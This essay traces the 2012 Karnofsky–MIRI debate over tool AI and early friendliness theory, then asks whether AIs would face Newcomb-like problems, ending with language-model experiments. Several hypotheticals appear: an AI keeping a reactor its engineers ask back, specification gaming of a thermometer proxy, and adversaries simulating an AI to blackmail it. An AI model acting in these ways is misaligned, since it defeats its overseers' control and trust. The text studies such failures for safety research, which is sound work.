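Karnofsky posted his full criticism on Less Wrong on 11 May 2012. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and he wanted to explain why it would not recommend a donation. He took personal responsibility for the arguments. He said they did not amount to a tight case because the institute's own arguments were too vague to rebut tightly. A year earlier he had given little weight to his own opinions on AI, but after many more discussions he thought his objections mattered and the institute had published no clear answer to them.

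Karnofsky supposed that the institute had built an AGI vastly more intelligent than any person and had a formal argument that the AGI's utility function was friendly. In this scenario, the institute believed the argument was airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still saw a more than 90 per cent chance that switching the machine on would be about as bad as switching on an unfriendly one. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this, and relied on Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography and on the lack of any chance to learn by trial.

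By this figure, an AGI built with the theory is more than 90 per cent likely to be disastrous. Even if one built without it were certain to be disastrous, the theory could lower the risk by less than ten percentage points.

Karnofsky also doubted that the theory would prove relevant. He thought this depended heavily on a sudden jump from ordinary software to a machine that surpasses people at everything, whereas he saw specialised programs overtaking people in one field after another. If this continued, the programs might make people so much better at preparing for AGI that earlier theory would become useless, or they might change the world beyond recognition. Even if there was a jump, friendliness might not be a separate property that needed a theory. As far as he knew, the programmers of Watson, IBM's program for playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could judge its intelligence only by whether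 its answers matched those of a well-informed person. If developers measure intelligence in this way, a system that becomes more intelligent will also behave more as they want. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

The Watson example is the weakest part of the objection, since a capable machine with other goals could still give the answers its checkers want.

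Both figures are Karnofsky's judgements, not the results of a calculation. The previous June he had told Tallinn that numbers could make a message less clear when he had little sense of the probability. He had also said that by "almost guaranteeing" he meant about as high a probability as he was willing to give on questions of this sort. "Over 90 per cent" probably means something similar. His objections are about "Friendliness theory" as a whole and do not mention Löb's theorem or decision theory. The draft on tiling agents was still a year away.

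Karnofsky put the chance that the institute's concepts would matter at less than 10 per cent, and the chance that a carefully checked design would work even then at less than 10 per cent. He did not multiply these figures, but together they give the theory less than a 1 per cent chance of leading to a safe AGI. Somebody with Tallinn's estimates could still think the work worth funding. If a disaster is 10 per cent likely, a 1 per cent chance of averting it is a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everybody alive, for about half a million dollars a year.

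Karnofsky rejected arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous benefit, and he noted that the institute's most prominent people rejected them too. He also thought that if the institute's work changed the risk of human extinction at all, it would increase that risk, because the institute encouraged people to build powerful agents and let them loose. Fortunately, he wrote, the work was far more likely to have no effect. Someone who accepts his view of the risk can't justify the work by the size of the stakes, because higher stakes make a harmful project worse.

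### Why tool AI would make early theory unnecessary

The post centred on the Google Maps idea from the emails, now named "tool AI". An agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out, while a tool makes the same calculation but only displays the result, with an explanation. In the power station, an agent would move the control rods itself, whereas a tool would show the operator the highest-scoring position and the predicted temperatures, and the operator would move the rods or ask for another suggestion. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software worked as a tool or easily could, and that people should expect the same of AGI unless somebody showed otherwise.

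He thought this made early theory a waste because a tool with general intelligence could help people work out how to build a safe agent. It could show its reasoning and predict what an agent with a given utility function would do before anyone built one. Researchers with such a tool would have little use for a theory that others had produced without it.

His other reason was that the theory would probably apply only where programmers had a safer option. The theory is meant to help them write a friendly utility function, so it is useful only if they can build an AGI by a method that lets them write one by hand. But he argued that with such a method, they could also replace the instruction to carry out the best action with an instruction to display it, which would be safer. A method that does not allow this, such as copying a human brain into software, probably also leaves no place to put a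 friendly utility function.

People who could build tools might still choose to build agents, for example to get ahead of competitors. Karnofsky replied that a programmer who did this would already be ignoring ordinary caution, and would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of friendliness. This seems right about reckless people, but many developers are neither reckless nor especially careful. The owner of a power station may want a controller that acts by itself because operators are slow and expensive. The owner might welcome a theory that made the controller safer, if it did not cost too much.

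Karnofsky thought that a tool could help improve itself, in a process that would end after a set number of rounds or at a set level of intelligence. If the designers know the number of rounds in advance, even a proof-based agent can use descending trust to get past the Löbian obstacle. So Karnofsky's proposal, if it worked, would remove much of the need for a theory of tiling agents.

Decision theory is harder to avoid. To score an action, a tool has to predict what will happen if the user takes it, so it needs a decision theory too. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential tool would recommend taking only box B, and a causal one would recommend taking both boxes. The user can reject the advice, which makes a mistake less dangerous, but someone still has to know which advice is good.

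### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered within about six weeks. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he argued that a tool sounds safe only because people describe it in ordinary English. Karnofsky's design had four parts that nobody knew how to build: one to understand what the user wants, one to model the world, one to find good plans, and one to explain them.

Finding plans is hard because no system can check every possible action. Yudkowsky gave the example of Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check whether a series of moves solves the puzzle, but it took researchers about thirty years to produce a program that can solve any position in at most 20 moves, and they had to study the puzzle's deep structure to do it. An AGI that improved on human plans would have to do similar original research and write its own programs. The plan it found would depend on how it searched as well as on what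 the user wanted.

Explaining plans is no easier. If a chess program tells you to move a pawn and you ask why, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Designers might therefore reward a system for plans whose outcomes people can understand and predict accurately. A commenter on Less Wrong had imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die of it soon. In despair, he kills himself, which ends the disease at no treatment cost.

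Yudkowsky used these examples to argue that a tool would need the same kind of expert as an agent. He described a Friendly AI programmer as someone who can look at a mathematical specification and see what it would do in the real world. Work on timeless decision theory, for instance, meant seeing that an agent using a particular formal decision rule would be open to blackmail, and finding a rule without that weakness. He said he would want mostly the same team even if tools turned out to be the best approach.

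But if everybody knew in advance that the system would never modify itself, he would put less emphasis on finding someone with experience in "reflective math", and would not waste additional time specialising in reflection. He thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that anyone could build a smarter-than-human system without self-improvement. So the two men nearly agreed on whether tool AI would make the Löbian work pointless, but disagreed about how likely it was that people could do without self-modification.

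Yudkowsky also answered the suggestion that a philosopher AI would make the institute obsolete. The programmers of a chess computer don't know which moves it will choose, but they understand what winning is and how the program searches for a win. Nobody has a comparable understanding of philosophy. He could not see how to write a program that would *knowably* get the right answer to a hard philosophical question unless the programmer already had the answer. This is a strong argument against handing everything over to a machine, but a weaker one against Karnofsky's more modest prediction that people with better software would overtake people without it. Those with the software might still have to judge the answers themselves, but they could reach them much sooner.

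Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could possibly know that a checked design had a 90 per cent chance of disaster. He argued that the human mind is complicated but not infinitely so, and that people want a limited number of things. He did not see how somebody could be confident in advance that a large group of sane and intelligent people would all miss something fatal. He said he would be pretty relaxed about the outcome if humanity had 200 years to solve the problem and there was no penalty for guessing wrong. Karnofsky's objection, however, was about that penalty. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to doubt the 90 per cent figure, but he did not explain how people would find their mistakes without being able to try anything.

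Karnofsky took this up in a comment, using AIXI, the idealised reward-maximising agent, as an example. He proposed that programmers write a version that prints the plan it would follow and answers questions about it, but cannot carry it out. If the plan looks destructive, they change the program and try again. If they like the plan, they carry it out by other means, and they automate more of the process only after it has worked reliably many times. He claimed that this would be better than developing a theory before a working AGI existed, because it would rest on experiment.

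Yudkowsky's answer gave the exchange's best example of theory that a tool would need. AIXI predicts its own inputs by combining a huge number of programs, which may represent the world in any way. Its designers can therefore tell it to seek certain inputs, but nobody knows how to give it a goal about anything beyond those inputs. They could ask for a plan that keeps the thermometer reading low, but not for one that keeps the reactor cool, because they cannot find the reactor in its model of the world. He called this an unsolved problem even in a very simple simulated universe with unlimited computing power.

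Karnofsky's procedure might catch the mistake if the printed plan said that somebody should put ice on the thermometer, but it might well miss it in a subtler plan. Work on this problem in 2012 would have been useful for both kinds of AI. However, the problem is how to specify goals, and solving the Löbian obstacle would not help with that.

### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser read Karnofsky's post in draft and said that its complaints were either correct or wrong in ways that the institute had not clearly explained. In his long reply on 10 July 2012, he agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it lacked impressive endorsements, which, as far as he knew, it had not tried very hard to get. He thought that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that its leaders had at many times been pretty irrational about running it. He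 also accepted that Karnofsky was right to be concerned about a theft of about $118,000 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Karnofsky had complained that the staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI or theory. Muehlhauser explained that they had been building a movement first, because a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of very able mathematicians who cared about the problem. Until recently there had not been enough of either.

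He conceded much less about the arguments. He was glad that Karnofsky thought Friendly AI very hard, because the institute had spent much of its effort trying to convince people of this. He argued that if tool AI was not a safer alternative, the claim about the checked design meant only that theory could reduce the risk without removing it, which the institute had always said. He did not address the size of the reduction, though a donor would want to know whether to expect a theory that halves the risk or one that lowers it from 100 to 95 per cent. He added that caution by a few developers would not be enough, because even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent.

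Muehlhauser answered the charge of irrelevance by saying that the institute wanted to create a team of experts on how mathematical objects would affect the things people value, and was not committed to one approach to Friendly AI whatever happened. Part of the experts' job would be to judge which research was likely to stay relevant as AI developed. He argued that people would need such experts however the technology turned out, since any AGI would be a mathematical object with large consequences. He denied that the case for this work depended on a sudden takeoff. In his view, machines would eventually do most tasks but would not necessarily do what people liked, and research could improve the odds of a good outcome. He thought it was better to start early because the problems might take a long time to solve and AI might arrive sooner than expected.

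### Whether the replies met the objection

Between them, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser gave a good answer to the claim that tool AI is an obvious and safe alternative. Their answer to the claim that early theory would prove irrelevant was weaker. Karnofsky had predicted that a body of theory would become useless, and they mostly replied that a group of skilled people would remain useful. That may well be true, since people can change direction when the technology does, but it doesn't show that a theorem about proof-based agents would stay relevant.

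But a group of experts has to choose what to work on, and Muehlhauser gave no reason in his reply to think that the institute was choosing well. He proposed that the experts themselves should judge which research would be relevant, while Karnofsky's complaint was that their judgement had never faced a demanding test. Muehlhauser acknowledged that feedback was very hard to get in research that looks decades ahead, but he thought that commercial products, which Karnofsky had suggested as a test, would be a distraction.

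The case for worrying about AI is also broader than the case for any particular theory. Muehlhauser described many ways in which machines might do harm, and his argument holds if even one of them is real. The Löbian work applies only to a machine that rewrites itself again and again and relies on something like proof when it does so. Someone can therefore accept everything Muehlhauser said about AI and still agree with Karnofsky about that work. Karnofsky never showed that the institute's problems were the wrong ones. He gave general reasons for expecting most early theory to go to waste, and these would have applied equally to the work on goals that Yudkowsky described in his comment. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Karnofsky was still asking whether the technical problems were likely to add value.

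Systems built since then have borne out Karnofsky's view that a general system could begin as a tool. A language model by itself only produces text, and most early users read its answers and decided for themselves what to do, much as they would with Google Maps. Tallinn was also right that it would take little to turn such a tool into an agent. Developers did it with short programs that prompt the model for the next step, carry it out, and repeat.

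### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that his views had changed considerably on AI, the effective altruism community, and what makes an idea promising. He explained why in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

He changed his mind most about experts. In 2012 he had believed that an important subject would normally have a community of people who understood it. Hardly any of them endorsed the institute, so he inferred that they had strong arguments against it and were not bothering to state them. He guessed that these arguments concerned the difference between tools and agents, partly because friends in technical fields found the idea of a tool intuitive. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning and gathered that their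 colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no definite reasons to dismiss it.

The response to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also surprised Karnofsky. He thought the book made much the same arguments as MIRI, more clearly and carefully, and he had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. But Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a problem, and Karnofsky found none of the published criticisms convincing. He saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. By early 2015, he had concluded that the risk was real and that no established field had the relevant expertise. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the risk than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

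He had changed his mind about the danger and about whom to listen to. That doesn't settle whether the theory would prove useful, because the silence of experts had been only one of his reasons for doubting its usefulness. He had also argued in 2012 that better tools would overtake the theory, and in the longer document he doesn't withdraw that argument or return to either of the figures above 90 per cent.

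He did become less confident about tool AI after learning more about deep learning, which trains large networks of adjustable numbers on data, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. With these methods, it might be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool, and extremely hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. He had previously thought both possibilities unlikely. He now saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he still thought it had some potential.

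That undermines his strongest argument against the institute but doesn't help the institute's theory much. He had written in 2012 that most methods that ruled out tools would also rule out a utility function designed by hand. Deep learning seems to be largely such a method. If its inner workings are too obscure for a tool to explain itself, they are also too obscure for programmers to write a goal into it or prove that a rewrite has left the goal unchanged. So his new reason for doubting tools is also a reason to doubt that anyone could apply a theory about agents with explicit goals.

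His views on feedback also changed, though less. He had once thought that successful projects almost always came from trying something, seeing what happened and adjusting. Reading history convinced him that some people, including Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had done remarkably well mainly by reasoning. He also thought that research centres such as Bell Labs had produced great value with very little competition or accountability. He now saw some room for speculative work without quick feedback, which made him more willing to support efforts to anticipate the risks of AI. But he still considered feedback very powerful and thought people should be more careful about projects without it, and he believed that much of the effective altruism community gave it too little weight.

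## Whether an AI would ever face Newcomb-like problems

Karnofsky expected early theory of almost any kind to go to waste. The institute's decision theory also faced a narrower doubt, that an AI might never need it. The institute's researchers objected to causal decision theory mainly because an agent that uses it loses money to predictors and fails to cooperate with copies of itself. But a machine that runs a power station may never meet a predictor or a copy of itself, and if it doesn't, causal decision theory will work well enough.

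People in the institute's own circle argued for years, mostly in comment threads on Less Wrong, about whether an AI would ever face Newcomb-like problems. That question is separate from which choice is rational in Newcomb's problem. A philosopher who would take both boxes can still think AIs will often face such choices.

Some theorists had other reasons for the work. In *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), Wei Dai named ten problems that had led him to updateless decision theory, with Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma at the bottom. Above them he listed puzzles about an agent that doesn't know which of several identical copies it is, and the question of how something like AIXI could care about the outside world as well as its own inputs. Dai told a critic in the comments that his interest was mostly philosophical, and that he had written one of the posts behind the list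 in 1997, before he had any interest in AI.

MIRI could not rely on that defence, because it presented the work as safety research. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) called studying decision theory necessary for aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests. That claim is much easier to defend if such systems will encounter agents that can predict their choices.

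### How accurate a predictor has to be

The Predictor in the usual story is nearly infallible, which makes the whole problem look like fantasy. But an evidential agent takes only box B ("one-boxing") even with a very mediocre Predictor, as long as it is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. If it is right with probability p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both boxes ("two-boxing") is worth

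p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when p, the probability that the Predictor is right, is greater than 0.5005. If the Predictor is right 51 per cent of the time, one-boxing is worth $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000. The threshold is so low because box B may hold a thousand times as much as the open box. In general, if the open box holds a and box B may hold b, p has to exceed ½(1 + a/b). With $500,000 in the open box, the Predictor would have to be right more than three times in four.

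A causal agent takes both boxes however accurate the opponent is, so an opponent who guesses slightly better than chance is enough to make causal and evidential decision theory disagree. But how the opponent guesses also matters. DavidS, commenting on Less Wrong, imagined an eccentric billionaire called Mr. Psi, who interviews guests for hours and then plays the game with $1 in the open box and $1,000 or nothing in the other. In his records of 463 games, guests who took one box averaged $216, and guests who took both averaged $113. On those figures an evidential agent takes one box. But a guest who searches the filing cabinet finds that Mr. Psi uses only one interview answer, putting in the $1,000 for people who believe in God and leaving it out for atheists.

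A guest who learns this should take both boxes for the extra dollar, since the choice has no bearing on what Mr. Psi did. The case is like the gum example, in which a gene caused both the chewing and the illness. For an AI, a rival who knows only that controllers from a certain manufacturer tend to cooperate is rather like Mr. Psi, while one who has read the controller's code and worked out what it will do is much more like Newcomb's Predictor.

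### Soares's case that such problems are normal

Nate Soares of MIRI made the fullest case in September 2014. MIRI's *Nate Soares speaking at Purdue University* (2014) announced a talk that month in which he would argue that modern decision theories systematically lose many games. In a blog post also published on Less Wrong, he went further and argued that Newcomb-like problems are the norm for people, because they arise whenever others learn something about what a person will decide and act on it.

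Soares's evidence was mostly about people. They form impressions of each other almost at once, read expressions that nobody fully controls, and ask about a person's reputation before they hire or lend. When Soares worked at Google and needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, he tailored his pitch to what he expected would persuade each one. Poker and the board game Diplomacy are largely contests in reading other players' intentions while hiding one's own.

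He worked through a job interview as an example. An applicant who looks confident on arrival gets a job worth $100,000, whatever happens next. An applicant who looks shy gets nothing if timid in the interview, and is laughed at if bold, which is worth −$10. People who are going to be timid look shy on arrival, and people who are going to be bold look confident. Once the interview has begun, being timid can only help, since the choice matters only if the applicant looked shy. A causal agent will therefore be timid, so it will look shy on arrival and get nothing.

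One commenter thought that Soares had defined the problems far too broadly by requiring only a correlation between the leaked information and the agent's choice. The gum example has such a correlation too, but there the correlation gives nobody a reason to refuse gum. Soares agreed and changed his wording to require that different information would have leaked if the agent had been going to act differently.

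Another commenter, dankane, doubted that the interview met this condition. Some people mind being laughed at more than others, and this could make them both look shy and act timidly. If so, deciding to be bold would not make them look less shy. dankane argued that a causal agent in that position might have reason to change its values, but not its decision theory. It is hard to settle which account is right about people, and the answer probably varies from one applicant to another.

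A program's decisions are often easier to predict than a person's, because someone who reads its code or runs it learns about the decision procedure itself rather than a trait that happens to go with it. So the argument is stronger for AIs than for the job applicants and poker players Soares used to make it.

### How an AI might meet a predictor or a copy

Soares said in a comment that any AI faces Newcomb-like difficulties if it deals with people who know its source code, even slightly. The most obvious such people are its programmers. Suppose the engineers at the power station consider giving their AI control of a second reactor, on condition that it hands the reactor back when they ask. Once the AI has the reactor, handing it back does nothing for its goals, so a causal agent will keep it. Engineers who understand the code can foresee this, so they never hand over the reactor, even if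 both sides would have gained.

In the problem philosophers call Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will rescue him only if he seems likely to pay on reaching town. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that the driver may judge correctly that the man intends to pay, but the man may then meet someone in town with a clever argument against paying and keep his money. Engineers have a similar problem with a machine that keeps learning, because the code they inspect may not determine what the machine does months later.

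Readable code can help as well as harm, as the programs that cooperate by finding proofs about each other showed.

An AI may also meet copies of itself, since a program is easy to run twice. If two copies of a causal agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect, because each treats the other's choice as fixed. This game doesn't require a predictor. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a Less Wrong post, gives the updateless answer that until you learn which copy you are, "You're all your copies at once." An agent that thinks this way chooses for both players and cooperates.

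Even a single machine can face a Newcomb-like problem if it forgets things. One of Soares's readers preferred to argue from the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. A driver gets 0 for taking the first exit from a motorway, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both, but can't remember at an exit whether it is the first or the second. The same plan therefore has to cover both exits. Always turning off gives 0 and never turning off gives 1, while the best plan, driving on with probability 2/3 at each exit, gives 4/3 on average. A controller that restarts without its memory has a similar difficulty, and the reader thought this made the updateless approach necessary even in a universe with only one agent.

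Finally, a rival or an overseer might predict an AI by running a simulation of it. This is less of a problem for a causal agent than one would expect. If the Predictor works by running an exact copy, the agent can't tell whether it is the real player or the copy. Let s be its probability of being the copy. If it is the copy, one-boxing causes the Predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real player's box. If it is the real player, two-boxing gains it $1,000. An agent that cares how much the real player gets will one-box when

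s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

which holds if s is above about one in a thousand. So a purely causal agent takes one box here, as long as it takes seriously the chance that it is being simulated and wants money for the original.

The argument fails if the Predictor reasons about the code without running it. Gary Drescher devised a version of the problem in which the agent is more powerful than the Predictor and can simulate it, so the agent knows what is in box B before it chooses. Even if box B is full, taking both boxes gains the agent another $1,000. The Predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out that an agent like this will always take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty, whereas a less powerful agent might have received the million.

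In the comments on Soares's post, lackofcheese and SilentCal came to a similar conclusion about AIXI, which no computer can run. The Predictor would be far less clever than AIXI and could not compute its actions step by step. But it could still predict that AIXI would take both boxes, just by noticing that AIXI would find out, or assume, that the contents were already fixed.

### Objections that the cases are rare or need no new theory

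One sceptic on Less Wrong replied to Soares that causal decision theory correctly solves every problem in which other agents can't read your mind, and that mind reading is uncommon. Philosophers have had the same worry. According to the abstract of a talk, *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, cases in which the decision rules disagree are rare and can often be handled by changing other parts of the problem.

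This can work for the second reactor. If the engineers give the AI a strong preference for keeping its word, a causal agent will return the reactor because it wants to, and they can see from the code that it will. Soares conceded that people manage in much the same way. They value honour and fairness for their own sake, which changes the payoffs, so they do well where a causal calculation without those values would fail. But when Vaniver, another commenter, proposed something similar for machines, Soares called it an unsatisfactory hack. Anybody can make a theory produce the right answer by giving the right outcome a high score, and Soares wanted to know what rule determines which outcome should get it.

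Vaniver mainly argued that the trouble lay in the agent's model of the world. He imagined Paul Ekman, the psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, as the Predictor. In one case, Ekman reads everything a player has written about decision theory before a certain date and fills the boxes accordingly. In the other, he watches the player's face during the choice itself. In the second case, the player's thoughts do influence the prediction. An accurate causal model would include that influence, so a causal agent using it would do the right thing without any new theory.

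Soares accepted most of this but replied that no event in the player's head affects a copy's choice. Getting the right answer for copies requires drawing a connection between two machines that don't affect each other, and a theory that allows such connections is no longer purely causal. By the end of the exchange they mostly agreed about what an agent should do. They differed over whether to call the repair a better model or a better theory, a distinction that matters less in engineering than in philosophy.

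A commenter on Dai's list treated copies as an engineering problem. When one controller drives two robot arms wired in parallel, a single variable represents the movement, and nothing important changes if two identical controllers drive one arm each. The engineer just writes down that both arms move. The commenter thought philosophers had made a mystery of a minor hardware detail. The engineer's solution is right, and it is more or less what the updateless theory recommends. But it works because the engineer knows about the second controller and includes it in the equations. An AI that encounters a copy nobody planned for has to add the copy to its equations itself, and a strictly causal AI will not do so.

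The blog post *Against Newcomb* (2025) denies that anything in the world resembles Newcomb's problem. It disputes a list of real cases that the Less Wrong user SilasBarta posted in 2011, and argues that the philosopher Terry Horgan's version, which frames the choice better, could never be realised. The post may be right about the strict problem with two boxes, but its argument is weaker against cases involving copies of a program, because computers routinely run the same program twice.

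Some everyday cases exist outside computing. Econlib quoted Yudkowsky's remark that markets can predict a central bank so well that a rise in interest rates today may have caused a reaction years earlier. Investors trade on what they expect the bank to do, long before it acts. Economists have studied this since the 1970s, and their usual remedy is for governments to commit in advance, by giving the bank a mandate and independence, so that people will believe it. This remedy didn't require replacing causal reasoning, which suggests that a causal agent might protect itself by making commitments early.

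### A causal agent that rewrites itself at noon

An AI can commit itself more thoroughly than a bank because it can change its own program. One Less Wrong commenter had asked a few two-boxers what program they would write to play for them if the Predictor could read it before filling the boxes. All of them said they would write one that takes a single box. An AI that uses causal decision theory and expects to meet predictors will rewrite itself to take one box for the same reason. If so, its designers hardly need to worry about which theory they start with.

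Yudkowsky's answer was that the repair is incomplete. Suppose a causal agent rewrites itself at noon. At two o'clock it plays Newcomb's problem twice, against two perfect predictors. One read its code at 11 and foresaw everything that would follow, including the rewriting. The other read the new code at 1. At noon, the agent compares two possible successors:

1. The first always takes only box B.
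2. The second takes only box B from the predictor that reads the code at 1, and takes both boxes from the one that read it at 11.

Either successor causes the later predictor to put in $1,000,000. The earlier predictor read the code at 11 and has already filled its box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does at noon can cause that to change. Whatever the probability that the earlier predictor's box is full, the second successor collects $1,000 more than the first, so the agent builds the second. The earlier predictor foresaw this and left its box empty.

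| Agent | Predictor that read the code at 11 | Predictor that read it at 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal agent that never rewrites itself | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Causal agent that rewrites itself at noon | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent that always one-boxed | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

Rewriting earns the agent nearly a million dollars. It also leaves nearly a million behind, for the sake of an extra $1,000.

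One commenter objected that even a causal agent has no motive to write in an exception for earlier predictors. A reply only told the commenter to read the literature. The motive is the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes, unless the exception costs more than that to write. If predictors who read the code early are very rare, a causal agent might well adopt the simpler rule. It would then do as well as an agent that always one-boxed, but only because the exception happened not to be worth writing.

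Followers of this debate call the successor "Son of CDT", after the initials of causal decision theory. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the moment when the parent produced its code as having "magical significance" for it. But the distinction depends on whether the rewriting caused the information the predictor used, rather than on clock time. A predictor that arrives at 1 and studies a copy of the code saved at 11 belongs in the same category as the earlier predictor. So does a distant agent that worked out the design by itself and never received anything from the AI.

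If the AI rewrites itself in its first second of operation, very few predictors will have had the chance to look at it beforehand. Those few include anyone who obtained an early version, any copies made from it, and the AI's designers, who know the original program better than anyone and decide what to trust it with. Soares gave Vaniver an example involving a copy. A researcher secretly copies you, has you play the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy, and erases every memory and record of it afterwards. You had never thought this possible, so you had made no commitment. An agent that reasons causally at that point defects, and so does its copy.

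Commenters used blackmail as a nastier example. An adversary simulates the AI from its original source code to find out whether threats will work on it. The AI could rewrite itself to ignore threats, which would discourage the adversary if the simulated version did the same. But a causal agent sees no causal link between its decision and the simulation's, so it sees no benefit in the change. Soares considered this the most serious kind of flaw, because the agent doesn't recognise it and so will never repair it.

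The example shows that self-repair is not a complete answer, but how much the remaining gap matters depends on how often somebody acts on knowledge from before the rewriting and how much is at stake when they do. Another Less Wrong commenter told Yudkowsky that he was "failing to suspend disbelief" about the alien AIs in his examples, and asked for cases likely to come up before it was settled whether the arrival of superintelligence had gone well. Somebody replied that a friendly AI might meet aliens at any time in the remaining life of the universe. That is a reason for an AI to have a good decision theory eventually, but not much of a reason for people to find one first.

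### Whether an AI could settle the matter itself

A reader asked Soares why an AI that has good goals and can improve itself would not also improve its decision theory until it reached the best one. The answer in the thread was that a bad theory can misjudge which changes are improvements. Different starting theories may therefore lead to different final theories, as in the noon example.

V_V, who argued at length with Soares's supporters, thought an AI could learn from experience what it could not work out by examining itself. If somebody posed Newcomb's problem to AIXI repeatedly, it would see that one-boxing pays better and learn to do it, as would much simpler learning programs. Lackofcheese answered that repetition changes the problem because it gives the agent a record to learn from, while the difficult case is a single round with high stakes. V_V's version is probably more realistic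 for ordinary dealings between an AI and the people around it, but it offers little reassurance about an event that happens only once.

The sharpest version of the objection came in a 2018 Facebook discussion. Michael Cohen, who agreed with MIRI on nearly everything else, thought a superintelligent causal agent with good goals had a more than 99 per cent chance of turning out well. He wanted MIRI to shift its effort from decision theory to problems such as giving an AI goals about the world outside its inputs. Yudkowsky answered with the ultimatum game, in which two agents may share $10 if they agree on a split. An agent using what he now called logical decision theory, the family that includes the timeless and updateless theories, could predictably refuse anything less than $9.99. A causal agent would take that refusal as fixed, offer $9.99 and keep a cent. Any successor it built would inherit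 the weakness, because the causal agent can't account for how building a different successor would change the other side's policy.

Cohen doubted that the other agent could tell which machines to bully. If having a causal reasoner among its ancestors is enough to make a machine a target, every machine that people build may be a target, since some of those people reason causally. Another participant added that the successor could hide its history. Cohen also argued that the first superintelligent AI, if it were at all useful, would prevent any rival able to exploit it from being built.

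Yudkowsky had already conceded that one could plausibly "get away with" causal decision theory in a first AGI if the machine considered only things near it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent across the board, and could not freely rewrite itself. He held that people still needed to understand the better theory to know which restrictions to impose, much as he would trust a programmer who chose a simple sorting method after understanding the complicated one. That is a fair point about engineering, but it makes the theory background knowledge for the designers, whereas the institute's early writing had treated it as something the machine itself would need.

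Dai thought the AI should ideally work out decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy, but he worried that it would do the philosophy badly. Causal decision theory worried him less than other mistakes, such as simulating a rival for too long and so giving the rival a reason to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favour. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he recalled that his theory had looked more like a clear advance early on, because it seemed to solve several problems at once.

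### What language models do in such problems

Soares and others described situations in the abstract that involved copies of an AI, readable programs and simulation, and each of these now exists in some form. Companies run many copies of one language model at the same time, and developers test a model in invented situations before deciding whether to release it. Several companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it to see how it behaves.

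Copies of a language model differ slightly from the copies in the thought experiments. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two copies given the same instructions may answer differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above, let r be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you. For an evidential agent, the expected payoff is 2r for cooperating and 3(1 − r) + r, or 3 − 2r, for defecting, so cooperating is better only if r is above 0.75. If copies agree only two times in three, even an evidential agent should defect. Whether a given model's copies agree often enough for the theories to recommend different choices is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may change with the wording of the instructions.

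In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of test questions about Newcomb-like problems, partly because they expected AI agents built on similar models to face such problems with each other. Some questions had agreed answers, such as what a theory recommends in a given case, while others asked for opinions on points where decision theorists disagree. The models tested differed a good deal in their opinions, but each was fairly consistent across kinds of question. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to favour evidential decision theory.

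This is only weak evidence against the fear that a capable machine will reason causally by default, because these models learned from text that includes the philosophers' arguments and many Less Wrong posts. A model's opinion about a puzzle may also be a poor guide to what it does when it has something to gain.

Olivia Long and Carter Teplica tested behaviour more directly in 2025. Four models played a repeated public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a common pool that grows and is then shared out. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by holding back. Telling the models that they were playing against themselves, rather than against another AI agent, significantly changed how much they cooperated. The game doesn't distinguish between decision theories, however, because over many rounds an agent following causal decision theory also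 has reason to cooperate, to encourage the others.

Training may matter more than anything a model has read. Suppose developers have two copies of a model play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and reward each for its own points. If the model cooperates with probability p, a copy that cooperates earns 2p points on average, and one that defects earns 1 + 2p. Defecting earns one point more at every value of p, so training reinforces it, and both copies end up with 1 point. If the developers instead reward each copy for the pair's total, cooperating earns 3 + p and defecting earns 2 + p, so training reinforces cooperation.

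An experiment on Kimi, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits the first pattern. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* gives the result in its title ("RL" is reinforcement learning). Kimi's stated opinions changed with the training. In one answer, it took a thoughtful group's majority support for evidential decision theory as a modest reason to agree. After a preliminary round of training, it chose causal decision theory and, in its reasoning, dismissed Less Wrong's users as amateurs who might simply be following Yudkowsky.

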